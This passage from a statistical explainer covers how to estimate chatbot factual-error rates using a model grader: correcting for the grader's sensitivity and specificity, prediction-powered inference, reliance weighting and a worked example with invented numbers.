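Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because there are 24 times as many correct responses as wrong ones. Lowering the specificity by one percentage point adds about ten false flags, while lowering the sensitivity by one point loses less than half a real one. The same imbalance affects the correction if the analyst has measured the grader badly. This table shows what the formula would give for the same 61 flags:

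| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (right) | 0.97 (right) | 4.0% |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 4.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 3.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 2.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 5.2% |

Being wrong about specificity by one point does more harm than being wrong about sensitivity by ten.

The problem gets worse as chatbots improve. If only 1% of responses were wrong, the same grader would flag 38 in 1,000, and only eight of those would be real errors. A perfect chatbot would appear to have an error rate of 3%. But above a true error rate of about 13%, the errors this grader misses outnumber the correct responses it flags, so the flagged rate is too low.

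The analyst also has to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity at the level being reported, claim or response. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of true claims has a claim-level specificity of 0.99. If its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one claim in about 7% of error-free responses with seven claims (1 − 0.99^7), so response-level specificity is only 0.93. That is too low to measure an error rate of a few percent without a very precise correction.

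### Margins that include the grader's uncertainty

The analyst estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of responses that both people and the grader have judged. Because the set is limited in size, those estimates have their own margins of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that includes them. (They apply it to accuracy instead of errors, so their "sensitivity" is what the formula below calls specificity.)

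standard error = √[f(1 − f)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Here f is the flagged rate, n is the number of responses graded, p is the corrected error rate, and Se and Sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ wrong responses and m₀ correct ones. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from uncertainty about the grader. The formula assumes independent responses. The interval Lee and colleagues recommend adds small adjustments for small samples.

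Suppose the grader from the example judges 3,000 responses. If its sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the 95% margin of error around the 4% estimate would be about 1.1 percentage points. If they are estimated from 200 wrong and 200 correct responses, the margin grows to 3.2 points, almost entirely because of uncertainty about specificity.

The calibration set should therefore contain mostly correct responses when errors are rare. A random set of 400, with about 16 wrong responses and 384 correct ones, lowers the margin to 2.6 points. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, perhaps ten correct and ten wrong responses, and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. Running the grader on more responses helps very little. With the same 400 labels, grading a million responses instead of 3,000 would lower the margin only from 2.6 to 2.4 points.

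Leaving out the correction is worse than having a wide margin of error. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, 95% intervals calculated from the grader's uncorrected verdicts almost never contained the true value, except where the grader's two kinds of mistake canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

But if people have to label 400 responses anyway, the analyst could skip the grader and report the share they found wrong. For a true rate of 4%, the margin of error would be 1.9 points, compared with 2.6 points for the Rogan-Gladen correction. The correction would do better only if this grader's specificity were above roughly 98%. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested seven models as judges of which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and found that human labels alone would have been more precise than any model's corrected verdicts. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini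 was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to be more precise than human labels alone.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method that statisticians introduced in 2023, combines human labels with the grader's verdicts in a different way. The analyst starts with the grader's rate on the full sample and adds the average gap between human and grader on a labelled subset:

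estimate = flagged rate in the full sample + (human error rate − flagged rate) in the labelled subset

Suppose the grader flags 6.1% of the full sample. In a random subset of 400, people find 16 wrong responses (4.0%), while the grader flags 25 (6.25%). The estimated error rate is 6.1% + 4.0% − 6.25%, or about 3.9%. The analyst does not need to calculate the grader's sensitivity or specificity.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the grader's verdicts count:

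estimate = human error rate + λ × (flagged rate in the full sample − flagged rate in the subset)

With λ = 1 this is the basic method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor grader does much less harm. For the grader in the example, the best value is a little under one half. The approximate margins show how much the choice of method matters when people label 400 responses and the grader judges 3,000:

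| Method | Which responses people label | Margin around 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 400 at random | 2.6 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 400 at random | 2.1 points |
| Human labels alone | 400 at random | 1.9 points |
| PPI++ | 400 at random | 1.5 points |
| Sampling by verdict | All 180 or so flagged responses, and 220 of those passed | 1.3 points |

The last method resembles the cardiology audit. The analyst counts the real errors among the flagged responses and adds an estimate of the errors among the passed ones. This method makes good use of people's time, but its margin of error is only a rough guide because the 220 passed responses would contain about two errors.

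Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled subset that represents the responses being measured. Suppose 4% of this year's responses are wrong and the grader flags 6.1%, but the analyst reuses labels from last year, when 10% of responses were wrong and the grader would have flagged 10.7%. The method would subtract the 0.7-point difference from 6.1% and report 5.4%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 4% as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity hadn't changed, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it.

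### Why a new model needs a new calibration

A grader's sensitivity and specificity often change when the chatbot changes. A better model may make mistakes that are harder to catch, such as giving 175 beats per minute instead of 170. It may also write longer answers, which give the grader more chances to raise a false alarm.

Suppose the old model's error rate was 4% and the new model's is 2%, but the analyst keeps using the old calibration, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. If the new model's errors are subtler and the grader catches only half of them, the corrected rate is 1.2%, which exaggerates the improvement. If longer answers instead lower the specificity to 0.95, the corrected rate is 4.5%, which makes the new model look worse than the old one.

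Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points lower. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with one calibration for both models widened this false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

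The correction failed because the judge was much worse at telling correct answers from false ones when grading Gemma. Fiedler measures this ability with Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mistake in the calibration.

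Calibrating each model separately removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead at 14.9 points. No formula can produce a reliable estimate from a grader this poor.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for every model, and the difference in J between models, all with their margins. A small difference isn't enough to justify a shared calibration. On mathematics questions the two models were almost tied, and the difference in J was compatible with zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. The safest approach for a chatbot that changes every few months is to label a fresh random sample after each change. Since the grader's strictness also varies by task, the analyst should check it separately on important topics such as medicine.

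### Claims with no public evidence

Web search can't settle every claim in an ordinary conversation. If a user uploads a lease and asks when the rent is due, the evidence is in the lease. FActScore's definition works well here if the grader has the lease, because it can check whether the lease supports the answer. A grader without the lease should mark the claim unsure. If it searches the web instead, it may find that rent is usually due on the first of the month and mark a correct answer of "the fifth" as false.

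Claims about the user's own circumstances are harder to judge. The cardiology grader separated these from general medical claims and automatically marked them unverifiable. This prevented false flags, but it also excluded the kind of statement a patient is most likely to act on. A grader could instead check each part of such advice. For example, in "Because you have atrial fibrillation and are 78, you should ask about a blood thinner," the grader can accept the diagnosis and age if the user supplied them, then check the general rule against a guideline. A clinician can judge whether the rule fits this person. If the chatbot assumed something the user never mentioned, such as normal kidney function, the grader should mark that assumption as unsupported.

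Contested questions violate the assumptions behind claim checking. *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains that FActScore assumes nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that information in the source doesn't conflict. Neither assumption holds for a question such as whether moderate drinking protects the heart. The grader can still check how the response describes the dispute. "Studies disagree" is a factual claim with plenty of public evidence, while "doctors have proved that wine prevents heart attacks" misstates the evidence and should count as false. Uncertainty in the subject needn't make grading unreliable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians were no more likely to disagree about a response when there was genuine medical ambiguity, but were more likely to disagree when context was missing.

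The grader will still be unsure about some claims, and the analyst has to account for them. If the grader marks 2% of claims false and 10% unsure, the error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 12%, before correcting for the grader's mistakes. People with better evidence, such as the uploaded document or a specialist's knowledge, can narrow that range by checking a random sample of the unsure claims. If they find that 15% of the sample is false, the estimate becomes 2% + 10% × 15%, or 3.5%.

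## Weighting errors by how much users rely on the answer

An error rate that counts every response equally treats a wrong release date for a film and a wrong dose of a heart medicine as the same mistake. A chatbot could get worse at medicine and better at film trivia without any change in its error rate, even though its users would be in more danger. Reliance weights correct for this by making an error count for more when the user is likelier to act on it or loses more by doing so. The weighted rate is

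weighted rate = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …)

Here e is 1 if the response contains an error and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the response's weight. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so equal weights give the unweighted error rate. If the sample overrepresents some kinds of response, the analyst multiplies each reliance weight by the sampling weight that corrects for this.

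The gap between the two rates has a simple form:

weighted rate − plain rate = covariance of weight and error ÷ average weight

The covariance between weights and errors is positive if errors are more common in responses with large weights. If errors are equally common at every weight, the covariance is zero and weighting doesn't change the error rate. So the case for weighting depends on whether chatbots err more, or less, where people rely on them most. Weighting also widens the margin of error, because unequal weights lower the effective sample size.

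### What a weight can stand for

An error usually harms a user only if they read the answer, believe it, miss the mistake and act on it, and the action has bad consequences. In principle, an analyst could estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, then multiply these chances together and by the size of the harm to get the expected harm if that response is wrong. The estimates should be based on how users treat wrong answers, because they may treat correct ones differently.

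No log records every aspect of users' reliance on an answer, so a practical weight will reflect only one or two aspects, and the analyst should say which.

| What the weight stands for | What an analyst could measure | How the measure fails |
|---|---|---|
| The user read the answer | Scrolling, and time on screen | An open window may have nobody in front of it |
| The user believed it | A survey straight after the answer, or the user's next message | The survey question may itself prompt doubt, and silence can look like belief |
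| The user didn't check it | Clicks on sources, and browsing logs | Logs miss a phone call to a pharmacist, and a click doesn't mean the user read the page |
| The user acted on it | Copied text, later messages or a later survey | Most actions happen outside the chat, and people forget where they got an idea |
| A mistake would be costly | A model that classifies topics or stakes, or records of later outcomes | One topic covers trivial and serious questions, and outcomes have many causes |

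The consequences of an error are the easiest factor to estimate on a large scale, because a model can read each conversation and judge the stakes. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 250,000 conversations, prompted a model to rate how significant the consequences would be if the outcome were wrong, using a scale of minimal, moderate and high stakes. Examples of high stakes include a regulatory filing and a software release that affects thousands of users. A classifier like this can judge only what the user typed, so "How much ibuprofen can I take?" looks routine if a user with kidney disease doesn't mention it.

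Whether people act on an answer is easier to observe in a laboratory. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's answers during three tasks, then measured how much these influenced participants' final submissions. A company could do something similar by checking whether users copy a false passage, though that wouldn't show what they did with it afterwards. Even a record of harm wouldn't show how much the chatbot contributed, since people can misread a good answer. In a trial of medical decisions, lay people using chatbots did worse than the same chatbots did alone.

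### Clicks and browsing logs

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) provides the best field evidence on whether people open the sources behind an AI answer. In March 2025, 900 US adults let Pew record their browsing through an app. In April, Pew reran their 68,879 Google searches to see which produced an AI summary, and 12,593 did. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without one.

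The 1% doesn't mean that people believed the summary the other 99% of the time, because many searches aren't worth checking and some users may have ignored the summary. Pew looked only at the next page each person visited and at up to three sources per summary, so it missed anyone who opened a source later or on another device. Some summaries had probably also changed by April. The difference between 8% and 15% may partly reflect the kind of search, because longer queries and questions trigger summaries more often. But these problems would have to be enormous to hide a habit of opening the sources.

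People don't open many sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. The rates of hovering over references and clicking on them were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Twelve students are far too few to give a general rate, but being asked to evaluate the answers should have encouraged them to check the references.

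Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded much more checking. They gave 199 people six factual questions alongside a chatbot that was right on about half of them, and a browser extension logged the pages each person opened. 82 people visited at least one website other than an AI tool for every question, and 63 never visited one. These participants probably checked more than Pew's panel because the page had a web search button and they knew the extension was tracking them.

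The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. Checking depended mostly on the person, and people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other websites. A weight for unchecked answers may therefore reflect differences between users more than differences between responses. That makes it awkward to estimate, because researchers would have to follow individuals across the web.

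Checking also didn't reliably help. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened more ordinary websites were not significantly more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which search results mislead, so the answers were unusually hard to check. Still, the fact that a user looked something up doesn't justify giving the response zero weight.

People's reports of their own checking are less informative. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), only 8.5% of respondents reported rarely verifying chatbot answers, whereas 32% of people in the browser experiment never opened a non-AI site. The groups and tasks differ, so the gap isn't a clean measure of how much people exaggerate. Self-reports can also conflict with each other. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reported moderate double-checking, yet on average neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI answers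 are accurate unless proven otherwise. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies and concluded that satisfaction and self-reported confidence are not good enough proxies for appropriate reliance. They suggest that behavior such as consulting a source or revising an answer may be more direct evidence.

### Follow-up messages

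A company that can't see its users' browsing can still read their next messages. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a model to label users' replies to 368,644 chatbot answers from ShareChat and WildChat that contained a checkable claim or a recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases.

The other 71.3% did not necessarily believe the answer, because someone who checked it elsewhere and then carried on counts as accepting it. The data also leave out every answer that got no reply, though some of those users may have left to act on the advice. Averages also hide a lot of variation. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned the chatbot in more than 70% of those exchanges.

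The same signal can also point to either more or less reliance on the answer. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 multi-turn conversations with Claude from one week in January. When Claude produced a finished item such as a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the chat. They may have trusted polished work too much, which would justify a larger weight, or they may have tested the app somewhere else, which would justify a smaller one.

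Follow-up questions don't show that a user has noticed something wrong. In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants asked follow-up questions about 34% of an assistant's correct answers and 29% of its wrong ones. When the assistant was wrong, they spent less time on the question and felt slightly more confident in their own answers. They answered 67% of questions correctly when the assistant was right and 25% when it was wrong.

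### Experiments with wrong answers

Several recent experiments have measured how often people accept answers that the researchers know to be false. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender". According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they used reasoning problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and gave one group a chatbot that they had secretly programmed to be either right or confidently wrong. Participants accepted the chatbot's wrong answers about 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*.

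Having a chatbot available can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, because the model they used almost always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, and in the first experiment they did so 36% of the time without the chatbot and 6% with it. In a later experiment, access to the chatbot cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76.

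Gaining ten cents for a correct answer and losing ten cents for a wrong one made people somewhat more careful. With these stakes, people using the chatbot got 17% right, compared with 10% without them. But people facing the same stakes without the chatbot got 33% right.

Experience with a bad chatbot helps only if people learn that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a model. The model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the consistently right model 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time.

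These experiments don't give a single rate at which people believe errors. The acceptance rates of 80% and 48% come from different tasks, and Jones and colleagues instructed their model to argue for its answer, which a chatbot making an unintentional error might not do. Whether users get feedback is more useful for setting weights. Users find out within seconds that code doesn't run, but they may not notice a wrong tax rule until an audit. An analyst could reasonably give more weight to topics where users seldom find out they were misled.

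### Relying on a chatbot where one knows least

People mostly ask about things they don't know, so they often have trouble noticing errors in the answers they depend on most. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a user with expert knowledge of Italian comics who kept testing a model until it made something up. In two other conversations, the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Models also make more errors on obscure subjects, where few users can correct them. If reliance and error rise together, the covariance in the formula is positive and the unweighted error rate understates the harm.

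The experiments partly support this argument. Jones and colleagues found that, among participants who were already confident in their own answer, models were more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones. They found no clear difference among the other participants.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers about it, perhaps because they knew just enough to find those answers plausible. An analyst therefore shouldn't lower a response's weight because the user claims to know the subject. There is also little evidence on whether people scrutinize medical answers more closely than trivial ones. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that had compared different kinds of content in the same experiment.

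Surveys suggest that many people avoid chatbots for important matters, so reliance may not rise with the stakes. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center (2026), about four in ten said they used chatbots to search for information, but a quarter or fewer used them for medical advice. KFF (2026), a health policy organization, found that 32% of adults had asked AI about their health in the past year, while 80% had asked a professional. The film experiments measured behavior directly, and participants still consulted the chatbot on most questions when money was at stake (4.9 of six, compared with 5.4 otherwise).

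A third of adults is also a large group, and their questions are often personal. Among people in KFF's poll who used chatbots for health information, 41% had given a chatbot personal medical information such as test results. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026) found that users sought personal or practical guidance in 972 (71%) of 1,367 real conversations with legal content.

Many people who ask AI about their health have a doctor who could catch a mistake. More than half use AI to supplement their care, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), and 58% of the people in KFF's poll who had asked about their physical health said they later saw a clinician. But among adults aged 18 to 29, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had asked and not followed up with a doctor, so more than half of these young users had no later check from a clinician. Among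 health users under 30, 38% said a major reason for turning to AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

People do avoid asking chatbots some questions, but only to a limited extent, and this doesn't justify giving those questions smaller weights. If people ask fewer medical questions, a random sample of production traffic will contain fewer of them, so the estimate already accounts for avoidance. The people who do ask may have nobody else to consult, and if so, the answers they get deserve more weight.

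### Counting views in content moderation

Social media companies faced a similar problem in measuring harmful posts, because a simple count gives a post that nobody saw the same weight as one that went viral. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) therefore defines prevalence as views of violating content divided by views of all content. The company argued that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in 30 minutes. Facebook (2019) later said that online content does harm by being seen.

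YouTube uses the same idea for its violative view rate, the estimated percentage of views that go to rule-breaking videos. YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and calculates the rate from their decisions, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Each draw is a million times as likely to pick a video with a million views as a video with one view, so popular videos automatically count for more. The published rates start with late 2020, according to *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. Google also asked an outside reviewer to report on the sampling, and the review is on the website of Analysis Group, a consultancy.

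A random sample of a private chatbot's responses already largely weights errors by how many people see them, because each response usually has one reader. Counting views matters more when many people see the same text, as with a search summary or a widely shared chat. Prevalence and the violative view rate measure exposure, but not whether viewers believed the content or acted on it. They therefore support weighting errors by how many people saw them, but offer little guidance on other kinds of weight.

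A published rate can also change when the content hasn't. YouTube tightened its gambling policy in early 2025, which slightly raised the violative view rate, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose because better training had made the labels more accurate. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which could cause another shift. A publisher of chatbot error rates can account for such changes by grading one batch of responses under both the old and new rules and reporting the difference.

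### Value judgments in the weights

The main objection to reliance weights is that they present value judgments as measurements. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, has its classifier treat medical treatment, legal jeopardy and financial decisions above $10,000 or 20% of a person's assets as high-stakes, and romantic decisions and conflicts with friends as medium. Under these rules, a financial decision that could lose someone $9,000 of their $50,000 isn't high-stakes. Many people would say that ending a marriage matters more than a $10,000 investment. The rules are reasonable for a classifier, but no data could show that their boundaries are right.

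Weights give a company another way to make its chatbot look more accurate than it is. If the chatbot is poor at legal questions, the company can give them a low weight and report a lower overall error rate without changing any answers.

Leaving out the weights doesn't avoid value judgments, since the plain rate assumes that all errors matter equally, which hardly anyone believes. A better response is to set the weights before grading begins and publish the plain rate, the error rate and share of traffic for each domain, and the weights themselves. If every response in a domain has the same weight, readers who disagree can put in their own:

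weighted rate = sum of (share × weight × error rate) ÷ sum of (share × weight)

This doesn't work if the weights vary within a domain, for example because a classifier scored each conversation separately. The publisher would then need to split the domain into a few bands, such as low-stakes and high-stakes medical questions, and give the share and error rate for each.

The domain error rates can also show when the choice of weights doesn't affect how two models rank. If one model has a lower error rate than the other in every domain, its weighted rate will also be lower under any positive weights, as long as both calculations use the same traffic shares. The weights can change the ranking only when each model has the lower error rate in at least one domain.

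## A complete estimate worked with numbers

In this example, a company wants to publish its chatbot's error rate for October 2026. The company, chatbot and numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for a real product.

The company samples responses from its consumer app with web search on. It leaves out deleted chats and chats with attachments, which account for 12% of responses. Of the rest, 60% are fact-bearing, and these fall into three strata: health, law and money (10%), news (15%) and other facts (75%). The company draws 1,000 responses at random from each stratum, no more than one per conversation, and a grader with web access flags responses with suspected errors.

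People also label a separate random sample of 530 fact-bearing responses and find 30 wrong and 500 correct. The grader flags 24 of the wrong responses and 15 of the correct ones, so its sensitivity is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80 and its specificity is 485 ÷ 500 = 0.97.

### From flags to a published rate

The company weights each stratum's flagged rate by its share of traffic:

0.10 × 9% + 0.15 × 12% + 0.75 × 6% = 7.2%

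It then applies the Rogan-Gladen correction for the grader's mistakes:

(0.072 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.042 ÷ 0.77 = 5.5%

| Stratum | Share | Flagged | Corrected error rate | Expected real errors among the flags | Expected false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, law and money | 10% | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 7.8% | 62 | 28 |
| News | 15% | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 11.7% | 94 | 26 |
| Other facts | 75% | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 3.9% | 31 | 29 |
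| All fact-bearing responses | 100% | 7.2% | 5.5% | | |

The correction hardly changes the error rate for news, because the grader's missed errors nearly cancel out its false flags. For other facts, almost half the flags are false, so the error rate falls by a third.

The company can now answer several different questions with the same data. Suppose it gives an error about health, law or money a reliance weight of 10, an error about news a weight of 2 and any other error a weight of 1. The weighted rate is

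(0.10 × 10 × 7.8% + 0.15 × 2 × 11.7% + 0.75 × 1 × 3.9%) ÷ (0.10 × 10 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.75 × 1) = 6.9%

Over all responses, including those without claims, the error rate is 0.60 × 5.5% = 3.3%. A user who gets 20 fact-bearing responses a week gets at least one error in 1 − (1 − 0.055)^20, or about 67%, of weeks if errors are independent, and in fewer weeks if they cluster. The 67% figure also assumes that the user asks about the average mix of topics. Someone who asked only about news would get an error in about 92% of weeks.

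The 95% margin around the 5.5%, including uncertainty about the grader, is 2.6 percentage points. If the company had ignored the grader's mistakes, it would have reported 7.2% with a margin of 1.2 points, a range of 6.0% to 8.4% that doesn't even include its own corrected estimate. It can now publish something like this:

> In October 2026, 5.5% of fact-bearing responses in the consumer app, with web search on, contained at least one factual error, major or minor (95% interval: 2.9% to 8.0%). We sampled 3,000 responses at random within three topic groups. We excluded deleted chats and chats with attachments, which make up 12% of responses. A model graded the sample, and we corrected for its mistakes using 530 human labels.

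### Testing the assumptions

This table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the flags as they are.

| Change | Error rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Specificity is 0.95 instead of 0.97 | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity is 0.99 | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Sensitivity is 0.70 instead of 0.80 | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| Sensitivity is 0.90 | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Specificity is 0.93 for health, law and money only | 4.9% | 4.5% |
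| News is 25% of traffic and other facts 65% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Errors are twice as common in the excluded 12% | 6.1% | 7.8% |
| Health, law and money have a weight of 5 instead of 10 | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Health, law and money have a weight of 20 | 5.5% | 7.2% |

A two-point drop in specificity nearly halves the estimated error rate, while a ten-point change in sensitivity moves it by less than one point. The company can't comfortably rule out that drop in specificity. With 15 false flags among 500 correct responses, specificity is 0.97 and its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.951 to 0.982, so a drop to 0.95 falls only just outside the interval.

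Many calibration sets are smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. The model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, close to the invented grader's, but the specificity was measured on only 94 pairs, three of which the model got wrong. The Wilson interval for that specificity is roughly 0.91 to 0.99. Across that range, the invented chatbot's error rate could be anything from zero to nearly 8%.

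If specificity is below 0.94, the formula gives a negative error rate for other facts, which is impossible. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that this often happens with the Rogan-Gladen correction. It is better to treat a negative result as a sign that the assumed specificity is too low, or that the sample can't distinguish errors from false flags, than to report it as zero, as analysts usually do.

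A well-known Covid study ran into the same difficulty. Researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tested positive (1.5%). In validation, the test gave false positives for 2 of 401 people known not to have antibodies (0.5%). With so few false positives, the true rate could plausibly have been 1.5%, enough to explain all 50 positive results. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reports that any test sensitivity between 80% and 95% led to the same conclusion, and that the study did not settle how common past infection was. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) puts the 95% interval for prevalence at 0.09% to 3.51%.

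Pinterest uses a language model as a grader to estimate every day what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. Its rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). In the invented chatbot example, the false-flag rate is 3%, which is more than 40% of the measured rate of 7.2%, so publishing the uncorrected figure would be hard to defend.

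Correcting the overall rate isn't practical for much rarer errors, such as dangerous doses, because false flags would far outnumber real errors. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) covers similarly rare events: mentions of harm in pregnancy in police crash reports. It applied the correction only to reports selected by an initial filter, 78% of which were real cases. A chatbot company could do the same with answers about doses, but it would also have to sample the answers its filter didn't select.

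The table shows that if the grader is stricter about health, law and money than about other topics, the overall rate falls by only half a point, but the weighted rate falls from 6.9% to 4.5%. The company's 530 random labels include only about 53 responses on these topics, far too few to detect the difference. A company that publishes a weighted rate therefore needs extra labels for the topics it weights most heavily.

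### Where the next dollar should go

Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 51% of the variance in the 5.5% estimate, sampling error for 34%, and uncertainty about sensitivity for 15%.

The best first step is to use PPI++, the version of prediction-powered inference that adjusts how much the grader's verdicts count. It costs nothing, and the company can use it because the 530 labelled responses are a random sample of the same month's traffic. PPI++ gives an error rate of 5.6% with a margin of 1.5 points, instead of 5.5% with a margin of 2.6. This table compares further improvements, assuming a machine verdict costs $0.50 and a human label $20.

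| Change | Extra cost | Margin with Rogan-Gladen | Margin with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Grade 3,000 more responses | $1,500 | 2.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Grade an unlimited number of responses | Unlimited | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Label 530 more responses | $10,600 | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Raise the grader's specificity to 0.99 | Unknown | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |

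Once the company has switched to PPI++, it should spend any additional money on human labels, because doubling the labels brings the margin to 1.1 points, while grading more responses can't bring it below 1.4.

With the Rogan-Gladen correction, the next dollar is better spent on machine grading than on labels, even though the grader's specificity is the largest source of uncertainty. A label costs 40 times as much as a machine verdict, so $1,500 buys either 3,000 verdicts or 75 labels, and the verdicts reduce the margin of error slightly more. Beyond about 5,700 graded responses, labels are the better purchase. The general rule is to divide each source's share of the variance by the money already spent on reducing it, and to spend next where the result is highest.

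Improving the grader may be cheaper than either. Dobi and colleagues tune their grader's instructions mainly to reduce false flags, while keeping the share of violations it catches above a minimum. If the company changed its grader this way, it would have to recalibrate it.

The analyst can also choose more carefully which responses people label. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives rules for deciding when to pay for an expensive rater in addition to a cheap one. The savings depend partly on whether the cheap rater's mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of input. If most of them are on answers about local law, for example, the analyst should have people label more of those answers, then reweight the sample to match traffic.

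Drawing 1,000 responses from each stratum is a compromise. Sampling in proportion to traffic would cut the Rogan-Gladen margin on the overall rate from 2.6 to 2.4 points, but raise the margin on the weighted rate from 2.6 to 3.1, because only 300 responses would concern health, law or money.

Improving the reliance weights should come last. The company could pay for a large survey of how people use medical and legal answers, but varying the weight for those answers between 5 and 20 changes the weighted rate by only about half a percentage point. The weight for news matters more because news has the error rate furthest from the others. Raising that weight from 2 to 10 would increase the weighted rate from 6.9% to 8.7%. Even so, the company can publish the figures for each stratum at no cost, so that readers can choose their own weights.

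### A checklist for published rates

Reporting standards for AI tests already cover some of the information readers need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, calls for reporting the model version, a measure of uncertainty and whether anyone validated the automatic grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. An error rate for everyday use requires more information, because it describes a population of conversations.

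| Item | What the publisher should state | How an omission shows |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Product, plans, countries, languages and how the sample was drawn | The prompts are called "representative" or "real", but the publisher doesn't say of what |
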